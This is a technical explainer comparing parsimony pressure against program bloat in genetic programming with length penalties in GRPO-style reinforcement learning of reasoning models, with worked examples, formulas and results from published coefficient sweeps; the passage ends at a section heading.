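# Parsimony pressure and length penalties as controls on output growth

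## Why programs and reasoning traces grow during training

Parsimony pressure and length penalties control how long the outputs of an automated search become. In genetic programming (GP), a computer evolves a population of programs by selecting, recombining and mutating them. Parsimony pressure is any rule that makes larger programs less likely to be selected. Length penalties are used to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A length penalty lowers the reward for a response as its number of tokens (words or fragments of words) rises.

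In both fields, researchers noticed growth before they developed controls for it. In the early 1990s, genetic programming (GP) researchers found that the programs in their populations stayed at a fairly steady size for some generations, then began to grow quickly while their quality hardly changed. They called this bloat. In early 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model's responses grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of this growth may come from how the training objective is calculated.

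### One generation of genetic programming

A GP system usually stores a program as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and the inner nodes are functions such as addition. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the standard loop. The system creates random programs, runs each one, and compares its behaviour with the desired behaviour to get a number called fitness. It then picks parents according to fitness, makes children from them, and repeats the process with the children until it finds a good enough program or reaches the generation limit.

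Suppose the task is to find a program that computes x² + x, and the system tests each candidate at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The right outputs are 0, 2, 6 and 12. Fitness here is the total error over the four tests, so lower is better. A population of four might look like this, with each function written before its arguments:

| Program | Nodes | Outputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(* x x)` | 3 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
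| `(+ x x)` | 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| `(+ x 3)` | 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12 |
| `(+ (* x x) (* 0 (+ x 9)))` | 9 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 6 |

The last program, drawn as a tree, is:

```
         +
       /   \
      *     *
     / \   / \
    x   x 0   +
             / \
            x   9
```

Its right-hand branch, `(* 0 (+ x 9))`, always evaluates to zero, so the program behaves exactly like `(* x x)` but is three times the size.

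The system then selects parents. In tournament selection, the most common method in GP, it draws a few programs at random and makes the best one a parent, however small its lead. If it draws the nine-node program and `(+ x 3)`, the nine-node program wins. If it draws the nine-node program and `(* x x)`, they tie, because the six extra nodes don't affect raw fitness (the score before any adjustment for size). Suppose the nine-node program becomes the first parent and a second tournament selects `(+ x x)`.

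Subtree crossover then picks a node at random in each parent. In a copy of the first parent, it replaces the subtree at the chosen node with a copy of the subtree chosen from the second. The result depends heavily on where the cut falls:

- If the cut removes the whole branch `(* 0 (+ x 9))` and puts in a single `x`, the child is `(+ (* x x) x)`. It solves the problem with five nodes.
- If the cut removes `(* x x)` and puts in `x`, the child simply returns x. Its error is 14, which is worse than either parent.
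- If the cut removes the `9` and puts in all of `(+ x x)`, the child has eleven nodes and the same outputs as its first parent.

The third child is a small example of bloat. It takes more compute to run than its parent but will do no better or worse in the next tournament.

### Explanations of bloat

Programs sometimes have to grow, because a run typically starts from small random programs that may be too simple to pass every test. Poli and colleagues therefore define bloat as growth without significant return in fitness. They add that large programs take more computation to evolve and use, are hard to interpret, and may do poorly on inputs outside the test set.

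Researchers have proposed several causes, one of which is that inert code protects programs from crossover. In the nine-node program, three nodes (the lower `+` and the `x` and `9` beneath it) sit under a multiplication by zero, so a cut at any of them doesn't change the outputs. If every node is equally likely to be the cut point, a third of all cuts are harmless. The three-node program `(* x x)` has no inert nodes. Programs padded with inert code therefore have more children that work as well as they do, and the padding spreads.

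Removal bias is a more specific proposed explanation for growth. Inert code tends to sit low in the program tree, in subtrees that are smaller than average. When crossover replaces an inert subtree, the child keeps its parent's fitness, but the replacement is of average size. The children that keep their parents' fitness are therefore slightly larger than their parents on average.

Another explanation is that long programs far outnumber short ones at any given level of fitness, so a search tends to find long ones. This is because, beyond a certain size, the number of possible programs grows enormously with size while the distribution of fitness barely changes.

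The depth at which a program tree is modified may also matter. A change near the leaves usually affects the program's output less than a change near the root. Larger trees have more deep nodes where a change can occur, so their children are more likely to behave like their parents.

A later theory, crossover bias, attributes growth to the removal of small programs. Repeated crossover does not change the average program size, but it produces a great many tiny programs, some with only a single node. These are useless on almost any practical problem, so selection discards them, and the programs that survive are larger than average.

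None of these explanations is settled. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the protection account and found it incomplete. They attributed bloat mostly to the distribution of fitness among possible programs, and concluded that it is generally inherent in any search over variable-length outputs unless a bias counteracts it. Poli and colleagues (2008) still saw no single theory that the field accepted.

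There is firmer ground on the question of where in the loop growth enters. For crossover that treats the two parents symmetrically, Poli and McPhee derived an equation for the expected change in average program size from one generation to the next:

$$E[\mu(t+1)-\mu(t)] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \times \big(p(\ell,t)-\Phi(\ell,t)\big)$$

Here μ(t) is the average size in generation t, Φ(ℓ,t) is the share of the population that has size ℓ, and p(ℓ,t) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size. Suppose half the programs have three nodes and half have nine, so the average is six. If selection picks the larger ones 60% of the time, the expected average in the next generation is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6. Crossover does not appear in the calculation because on average it adds as much material as it removes. It can still change which sizes do well, as several of the theories above require,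 but average size rises only if selection favours larger programs, and parsimony pressure acts on that selection step.

### One step of GRPO

Training a reasoning model changes the weights of a single model rather than evolving a population. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The trainer takes a prompt, say a competition problem with a known answer, and has the model write a group of responses to it. Each sampled response is a rollout. An automatic checker gives a rollout the reward 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then turns each reward into an advantage, a number that places the rollout above or below the rest of its group:

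$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and G the number of rollouts. With rewards of only 1 and 0 the formula becomes simpler. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that if k rollouts out of N are correct, each correct one has the advantage √((N−k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(N−k)). Take a group of eight with two correct answers. The correct rollouts get +1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58 each. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards in that group teach the model nothing.

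Finally comes the update. Every token in a rollout carries the rollout's advantage. The trainer adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in that context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The quantity that the update tries to raise is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right),\qquad S_i=\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{w}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)$$

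Here S is a rollout's total over its tokens t. The ratio w is a token's probability under the weights being adjusted divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout, and w̄ is the same ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1. The clip removes the incentive to move w much beyond that band. The term that affects output length is the factor 1/|o|, where |o| is the number of tokens in the rollout.

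The group works roughly like a GP tournament, since whether a rollout is reinforced depends on the other rollouts it is compared with. As in GP, the basic score does not depend on size, so a correct answer of 400 tokens gets the same reward as a correct answer of 4,000.

### Why reasoning traces lengthen

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Training can lengthen it in two broad ways. The reward may favour length because longer attempts succeed more often on the problems at hand, or the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, may favour length for reasons unrelated to success. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* and show that both occur.

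Rewarding correct answers can make reasoning traces longer. A model that checks its steps, notices an error and tries another approach will solve some problems it would otherwise have missed. Those rollouts earn a positive advantage, so training makes every token in them more probable, including the wasted ones. Fatemi and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of long traces, accept that a model can reach a correct answer by continuing to generate tokens, and that training then reinforces the success however many tokens it used. The choice of training problems also matters a good deal. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on two datasets with the same algorithm. Its responses became shorter on a mix of science and chart questions, but longer when they added harder mathematics problems, which the team attributes to the more complex reasoning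 those problems need.

The loss affects length through the factor 1/|o|, which divides each rollout's advantage by its number of tokens. In the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, a wrong rollout of 500 tokens and a wrong rollout of 5,000 would both have an advantage of −0.58. After the division, each token gets about −0.0012 in the shorter rollout and about −0.00012 in the longer one, so the update discourages each token of the long mistake a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the tokens of the shorter answer get more encouragement. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model will drift towards shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong. Most of its answers are wrong early in training or on hard problems.

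The same team also found this division in implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO borrows its clipped update. PPO's published objective does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations they examined did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

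Fatemi and colleagues agree about the direction of the effect but dispute the explanation. They point out that in GRPO, a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number that divides it, so the denominator can't be considered alone. They argue instead that when a rollout has a negative advantage, the update can reduce the loss by making the token that ends the response less probable, which leads to longer responses. When the advantage is positive, stopping at that point becomes more probable.

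This argument does not depend on the division by length, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of the push. If the argument is right, removing the division should weaken the tendency to lengthen but not end it. However, the argument gives only the direction of the push on one token, not how much longer the average response will become.

The explanation is clearer for PPO, which in its usual setting assigns substantial credit or blame only to tokens near the end of a response. The total blame for a wrong answer therefore stays roughly constant whatever the answer's length, and the average per token shrinks as the answer grows. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as the responses lengthened, without any better reasoning, since the answers were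 wrong throughout.

Liu, Chen and colleagues built a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") that leaves out both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with each method. At first, length rose along with reward under both. Once the gains in reward slowed, responses kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. This is good evidence that some of the growth came from the objective, but because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the division by length.

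Other work also links longer outputs to training on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method and finds that the one that learns from both correct and incorrect responses produces longer outputs than the one that learns from correct responses only. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, in GRPO, training on positive examples alone favours short responses, while training on negative examples alone favours long ones.

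It is still unclear how strong the bias is. Liu, Yin and colleagues think that it matters little in GRPO itself, because correct and incorrect rollouts have roughly equal total influence on each step. They see a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that weights and clips whole responses rather than single tokens. In practice, GSPO's clipping discards more incorrect responses than correct ones, so the correct responses dominate the update and push the model toward brevity. When only the loss function differed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's responses grew longer during GRPO training and shorter during GSPO training. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore doesn't always make responses longer. Changing the loss function was enough to reverse the growth, and in their other experiment, changing the data was also enough.

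*R²PO* (2026) compares a base model with the same model after 100 steps of GRPO, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set. Correct answers averaged 211.6 tokens before training and 212.0 after, while incorrect answers grew by 5%, from 281.2 to 295.3. The length bias would produce this pattern, but so could training that fixes the easier mistakes first, since the remaining mistakes would come from harder problems, which draw longer answers anyway. The measurement covers only easy problems at the very start of training, and growth on harder material over a full run can be far larger.

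### Useful and surplus growth

GP researchers' distinction between needed growth and bloat also applies to reasoning traces. Growth is useful if the longer outputs solve more of the task, and surplus if shorter ones would have done as well. This distinction doesn't settle whether surplus reasoning is inert like the expression `(* 0 (+ x 9))`.

Useful and useless growth cost the same per token. The developer pays during training, when the model must write every rollout in full before the trainer can score it, and the operator pays again for every answer in use. Users also wait longer. Useful growth at least provides some benefit in return, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart because both produce the same curve of rising length. Even when length and accuracy rise together, the growth may not be useful, since the loss can lengthen a model's responses while the model is also getting better.

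Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers does not help much either. Fatemi and colleagues report that on the MATH-500 benchmark, the correct answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. Incorrect answers were longer in every model and benchmark they tried. But hard problems produce both long attempts and failures, so the gap does not establish that the extra tokens did any harm, or that a shorter attempt at the same problem would have succeeded.

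A better test is to shorten the traces and see what is lost. Fatemi and colleagues did this by giving the same model a second round of training, with PPO, on eight mathematics problems. The reward contained no penalty for length. They then chose a checkpoint that was short and still reasonably accurate:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
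| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

They describe accuracy as preserved, and the average over the four benchmarks rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, while length fell by 44% to 63%. The drop on AIME is about three answers out of 120 and could be chance. Most of the original length was evidently unnecessary on these tests, but the MATH-500 figure suggests that a small part of it improved accuracy.

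One can also train the same model twice, with and without a control on length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, did so with Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same mathematics problems and the same number of steps. Without a penalty the trained model used over 12,000 tokens per response on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% right. With the best-performing penalty it used about 6,600 and got 24.7% right. On this benchmark, then, nearly half of the unpenalised length was surplus by the ordinary measure of accuracy. (Accuracy on single answers is not the only measure, and the most frequent answer among many samples kept improving with length.)

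The unpenalised run divided its loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long wrong answer carried the same weight as a token in a short one. This avoided the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe, but the model's responses still ended up about twice as long as those of its more accurate counterpart. Correcting the loss is therefore unlikely to remove surplus length on its own. The surplus also differs between models. When Nohara and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best of the penalised ones.

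## Charging a fixed price for length

The most direct way to restrain growth is to combine quality and size in one score and charge the same amount for every extra unit of size. The GP version is linear parsimony pressure, which replaces raw fitness in the selection step with

$$g = xf + ys$$

Here f is a program's raw fitness, s is its size in nodes, and x and y are coefficients that the user fixes before the run. Lower values of f are better, as with total error, so the second term makes a program's score worse in proportion to its size.

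A tournament depends only on which program has the better score, so doubling both coefficients changes nothing. Only their ratio matters. If y is 1, then x is the number of nodes that one unit of fitness is worth. The four programs from the earlier example score as follows (inside the programs, `x` is still the input variable and has nothing to do with the coefficient):

| Program | Nodes | Total error | g when x = 32 | g when x = 2 |
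|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(* x x)` | 3 | 6 | 195 | 15 |
| `(+ x x)` | 3 | 8 | 259 | 19 |
| `(+ x 3)` | 3 | 12 | 387 | 27 |
| `(+ (* x x) (* 0 (+ x 9)))` | 9 | 6 | 201 | 21 |

With x at 32, the nine-node program loses to `(* x x)`, which it previously tied, because it has six more nodes. It still beats the two programs with larger errors. With x at 2, it also loses to `(+ x x)`, even though `(+ x x)` has a higher error. With x at 0.25, selection would prefer the single node `x`, which has an error of 14 and scores 4.5, to the exact solution `(+ (* x x) x)`, which scores 5.

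### The same price in tokens

For a reasoning model, the equivalent is a reward of

$$r = c - \lambda n$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens in the rollout, and λ is the price of one token. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show that most published length penalties have this additive structure: the task reward plus a coefficient times some function of length.

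*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses a version that is easier to set, subtracting α × L/L_max from the reward, where L is the response's length and L_max is the maximum length. It recommends a small α so that the penalty does not disturb the reward too much. With α at 0.1, a response of maximum length loses 0.1, so a correct answer earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0. In general, every correct answer outscores every wrong one as long as λ times the maximum length stays below 1. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because GRPO also compares correct answers with each other.

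### Kimi k1.5's length reward

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a multimodal reasoning model, describes a penalty that measures length relative to the other rollouts for the same prompt. The team had seen responses grow a great deal during reinforcement learning. They accepted that the growth improved performance, but considered it too costly in training and use. For each rollout they calculate

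$$u_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. The shortest rollout therefore gets +0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall in between. A correct answer receives u as its length reward. A wrong answer receives u only if u is negative, and otherwise zero. If all the rollouts have the same length, every length reward is zero. A group of four might look like this:

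| Tokens | Answer | u | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wrong | +0.50 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4,000 | Wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5,000 | Correct | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Wrong answers are penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. The team multiplies the length reward by a weight w, whose value they do not give, and adds it to the ordinary reward. The longest correct answer in a group then scores 1 − 0.5w and the best wrong answer scores 0, so any w below 2 keeps all the correct answers ahead of the wrong ones. They begin training without the penalty because it can slow early progress.

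This formula scores each answer's length relative to the others in its group, so the penalty per token depends on the gap between the shortest and longest rollouts. In the example, each extra token lowers a correct answer's reward by w/4,000. If the shortest and longest rollouts differed by only ten tokens, each extra token would lower it by w/10, 400 times as much. One unusually long rollout reduces the penalty per token. If a fifth rollout of 41,000 tokens joined the group, the length reward of the 5,000-token answer would rise from −0.5 to +0.4.

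Kimi's update also reinforces short wrong answers when a group has no correct ones, even though the length reward formula gives them no bonus. The update subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Suppose eight wrong answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens. The four shortest have a length reward of zero, but the group's mean is about −0.14w, so each ends up about 0.14w above it.

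### Luke and Panait's comparison

The main evidence for linear pressure in GP comes from *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (Luke and Panait, 2006). At the time, the usual way to control bloat was to limit tree depth. Luke and Panait added nine other methods, one at a time, to a baseline depth limit of 17 and tested each combination on four GP problems with populations of 1,000 programs.

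Luke and Panait wanted to know which methods worked well on each problem, and which worked with a single setting on every problem. The second matters more to someone with a new problem, who can't know the best setting in advance. To their surprise, linear parsimony pressure was the best method by this standard. With x at 32, 64, 128, 512 or 1024, it improved on depth limiting alone on all four problems. The largest value is 32 times the smallest, so the user did not have to choose x very precisely.

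The result applies to linear pressure combined with a depth limit. Luke and Panait report that such combinations generally worked better than either part alone, so a user who removed the depth limit might not get the same performance. The result also comes from only four problems, a small sample of what people use genetic programming for.

Luke and Panait still called linear pressure a gamble, because it ties size to the numerical value of fitness. A user has to decide how many nodes a unit of fitness is worth before seeing how fitness will change during the run. Whoever writes the fitness function sets the scale of that unit. If one person measures error in metres and another measures it in millimetres, the same x gives size penalties that differ by a factor of a thousand. A setting of x = 32 may therefore work badly on a fifth problem even though it gave good results on four others.

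### Why the right price changes

A fixed length penalty gives each one-unit reduction in error the same value, whatever the current error. If x is 32, lowering the error from 12 to 11 offsets 32 extra nodes, and so does lowering it from 1 to 0. But that last step may turn an approximate program into a correct one, and it may need the most new code.

A fixed length penalty also has more influence late in a run. Early on, programs differ widely in fitness. If two programs have errors of 5 and 12, the better one can be up to 223 nodes larger and still win. Later, selection has removed the poor programs and the survivors have similar errors, so size decides almost every tournament even though the coefficient has not changed. For example, a program with an error of 0.05 and 20 nodes scores 21.6, while one with an error of 0.02 and 22 nodes scores 22.64. The first program wins although its error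 is more than twice as large.

In the simplest case, a reasoning model's answer is either right or wrong, so the assumption applies across problems instead. With λ at 0.0001, a correct 300-token answer to an arithmetic question keeps 0.97 of its reward, while a correct 9,000-token answer to an olympiad problem keeps 0.1. The penalty barely affects the easy problem, where the model may well be wasting tokens, and removes most of the reward on the hard one, where the model may need them.

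### How standardisation cancels the price

GRPO adds a further complication through its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all the rollouts in a group are correct. Each reward is 1 − λn, so the distance from the mean is −λ(n − n̄), where n̄ is the average length. The standard deviation of the rewards is λσ_n, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is then

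$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{-\lambda(n_i-\bar{n})}{\lambda\sigma_n} = -\frac{n_i-\bar{n}}{\sigma_n}$$

and λ has disappeared. For eight correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens, the average length is 4,500 and the standard deviation is about 2,291. The shortest answer gets an advantage of 3,500/2,291, or +1.53, and the longest gets −1.53. This is true for any positive λ:

| λ | Rewards, shortest to longest | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
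|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999 to 0.992 | +1.53 to −1.53 | +0.0035 to −0.0035 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 to 0.92 | +1.53 to −1.53 | +0.035 to −0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 to 0.2 | +1.53 to −1.53 | +0.35 to −0.35 |

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive this cancellation for their own length penalty. They note that implementations of GRPO usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero, so the cancellation is complete only when λσ_n is much larger than that constant. If the constant were 0.000001, even a λ of 0.00000001 would still give the shortest answer an advantage of about 1.46.

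The formula of Li, Lou and colleagues covers other groups as well. For a reward R + λS, where R is the task reward and S is any length score, it gives an advantage of

$$\hat{A} = \frac{(R-\bar{R})+\lambda(S-\bar{S})}{\text{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

where the bars mark averages over the group. If every rollout has the same task reward, the first term is zero and the divisor is λ times the standard deviation of S, so λ cancels again. It makes no difference whether the shared task reward is 1 or 0. Under a plain token penalty, eight wrong answers of the same lengths also get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, so the model learns to fail briefly on the problems it can't solve.

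*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no length penalty, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G, where k of the G rollouts are correct. With eight rollouts, this is 0.5 for an even split and zero when all eight agree. Adding even a tiny length penalty gives a group that agrees a full-size update based entirely on length. As a model improves, more of its groups become all correct, and length decides more of the updates. The same problem arises in GP when fitness converges. Tournament selection also ignores the size of a lead, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

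GRPO's loss divides by response length, so this pressure is weaker per token in longer answers. The shortest answer's +1.53 becomes about +0.0015 for each of its 1,000 tokens, while the longest answer's −1.53 becomes about −0.0002 for each of its 8,000. The update therefore encourages each token of the short answer about eight times as strongly as it discourages each token of the long one.

### When the group contains right and wrong answers

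The coefficient does matter in mixed groups, and it can matter abruptly. Take the same eight lengths, but suppose that the problem is hard and only the four longest attempts succeed. The standardised advantages of the longest correct answer and the shortest wrong answer are:

| λ | Correct, 8,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.00001 | +0.97 | −0.97 |
| 0.0001 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
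| 0.0002 | −0.82 | +0.82 |

λ only doubles between the last two rows, but the training signal for these two answers reverses, so the model learns to avoid its longest correct solution and to repeat a short incorrect one. The sign changes at λ = 1/7,000, or about 0.00014. That threshold depends on the lengths in this group and on which answers are correct, so it would differ for another prompt, or for the same prompt later in training.

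In GRPO, changing λ has almost no effect in groups where all the answers are right or all are wrong, but in mixed groups a moderate change can reverse which answers training favors. Lowering λ therefore protects correct answers in mixed groups without weakening the pressure to shorten answers in the other groups.

### Leaving out or replacing the division

If the trainer subtracts the mean but skips the division, the advantages in an all-correct group are proportional to λ, as in the last column of the earlier table. With λ at 0.00001, the largest length advantage is 0.035. Correctness alone gives advantages of ±0.5 in an evenly split group, so length has about 7% as much influence per rollout. With the division, the figures are 1.53 and 1, so length has more influence than correctness. Skipping the division lets the user control the strength of the length penalty through λ again.

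Removing the division by the standard deviation does not solve the problem in mixed groups. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the 8,000-token correct answer still gets a negative advantage once λ passes 1/7,000. Removing the division also reduces the influence of hard problems with rare successes, because the size of a prompt's update becomes proportional to k(G−k)/G² instead of its square root, where k is the number of correct answers in a group of G. A group with one correct answer out of eight then has 44% of the influence of an evenly split group, down from 66%.

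Some trainers already avoid the division. Kimi's update and Dr. GRPO subtract only the mean. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) subtract the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and do not divide.

A trainer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every group then has the same divisor, so a small difference in length in one group stays small compared with a difference in correctness in another. *DLER* (2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, includes this change. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the accuracy losses people blame on crude length penalties come from poor optimisation. They report cutting output length by over 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. The result can't be credited to the new divisor alone, because the recipe also changes the clipping and the choice of prompts, and uses a length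 cap instead of a penalty per token.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares the two divisors more directly, though for recommendation rather than length penalties. A language model produces lists of items, and a list's reward can be the fraction of people who named a matching item. With eight rollouts and rewards of only 1 and 0, the standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups that contain both, so dividing by it does little harm. With fractional rewards, in the worst case, a match with one person's choice out of 40 can receive the same advantage as a match with everyone's. A run on Llama-3.2-3B with this scaling diverged after about 850 steps. However, a run on Qwen3.5-2B that also controlled length trained normally, and dividing by the group's standard deviation improved results on that model.

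For a reward like Kimi's, which depends on the other rollouts in the group, standardisation may also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines this for a reward that encourages diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted final probability of an answer by up to 0.19, and the probabilities in trained 9-billion-parameter models were within 0.01 of the predictions. The division can therefore affect more than the speed of learning, though the effect may not be as large for a length reward.

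Chang and colleagues keep the division but remove the groups that cause the problem by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates only on groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. The drawback is that this filter discards groups in which all eight answers are correct, where a shorter answer is probably safe. In their tests, GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50, and 600 steps to match its brevity. They attribute DAPO's advantage to a separate penalty for responses near the length limit, so the comparison is weak evidence about the filter's effect.

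### What happens when researchers vary the coefficient

The size of λ means little by itself, since some teams apply it to raw token counts and others to a score between 0 and 1. Sweeps within a single method are more useful. Arora and Zanette tried coefficients of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on a penalty that applies only to correct answers, and each increase made responses shorter and less accurate. After 100 training steps, one of their 7-billion-parameter models used about 50% fewer tokens on grade-school problems (GSM8K) with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on the harder MATH set with a loss of about one point, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy.

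Li, Lou and colleagues tested the same penalty with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.2 and found something quite different. Their results at step 800 were:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Coefficient 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Coefficient 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |

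A coefficient of 0.01 removed more than three quarters of the tokens on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by 11 points. Making the coefficient 20 times larger hardly changed the length but lowered accuracy by another 15 points. On AIME, the larger coefficient produced slightly longer responses than the smaller one. Li, Lou and colleagues conclude that the penalty favours shallow reasoning on easier benchmarks.

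Standardisation is a plausible part of the explanation. Their analysis assumes GRPO's standardised advantages, and on easy problems many groups would be all correct, so a small coefficient would have the same effect as a large one in those groups. But their runs were also eight times as long as Arora and Zanette's, so length may have had more time to fall. The accuracy gap between the two coefficients also shows that the cancellation was incomplete. The same team tried plain additive penalties with several values of λ. Length fell quickly and the task reward fell at every value, and a run with Kimi's formula collapsed.

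They propose multiplying the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha\, n_i/\bar{n}}$$

A wrong answer has a reward of zero, so its length no longer matters. The coefficient α still needs tuning. At α = 1.0, responses became much shorter but accuracy improved little over the starting model. The chosen value, 0.33, kept most of the gains from training, and lower values brought no consistent improvement. With α at 0.33, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens per response, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO without a penalty. Even with multiplication, length is still the only thing that varies in groups where every answer is correct, so the team filters those groups out.

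Other sweeps suggest that the best coefficient depends on the difficulty of the test. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compares coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025. Token use fell with each increase on both tests. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 86.5% with a coefficient of 0.3, while accuracy on AIME fell with each increase, from 24.9% to 23.1%. The AIME drop amounts to about half a problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with hard problems needing longer traces. The table above shows the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling on the easier benchmark. The difference may come from how each method turns rewards into advantages, which can matter as much as the coefficient.

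Chang and colleagues penalized only the tokens that come after the model has settled on its final answer. Responses averaged about 1,400 such tokens before training, so the team capped the coefficient at 0.0006 per token to keep the average reward of a correct answer above zero. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 250 steps at 0.0002 and at 0.0005. The lower coefficient gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. The coefficient therefore still had some effect under GRPO, presumably because many groups were mixed.

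A tenfold change in the penalty's weight can also matter little. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) tests weights of 0.0000001 and 0.00000001 for a penalty that adapts to each prompt. The smaller weight led to longer responses and slightly lower accuracy on MATH and AIME.

Accuracy figures in these experiments depend on the length limit used in testing as well as on the penalty. Chang and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and under that limit the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 37.7% on AIME 2024. Li, Lou and colleagues allowed longer responses, which averaged 13,213 tokens, and measured 52.4% for the same model. A penalised model can therefore appear to reason better under a tight limit when it has mainly learned to finish in time. Chang and colleagues found Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model 7.2% more accurate than the original across five benchmarks,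 and some of that gain probably comes from finishing within the limit more often.

Even a coefficient that suits the start of a run may not suit the rest of it, because the model's accuracy and typical response length both change during training. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object to fixed penalties because such penalties are hard to tune and do not adapt as the model changes.

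## Adjusting the price during training

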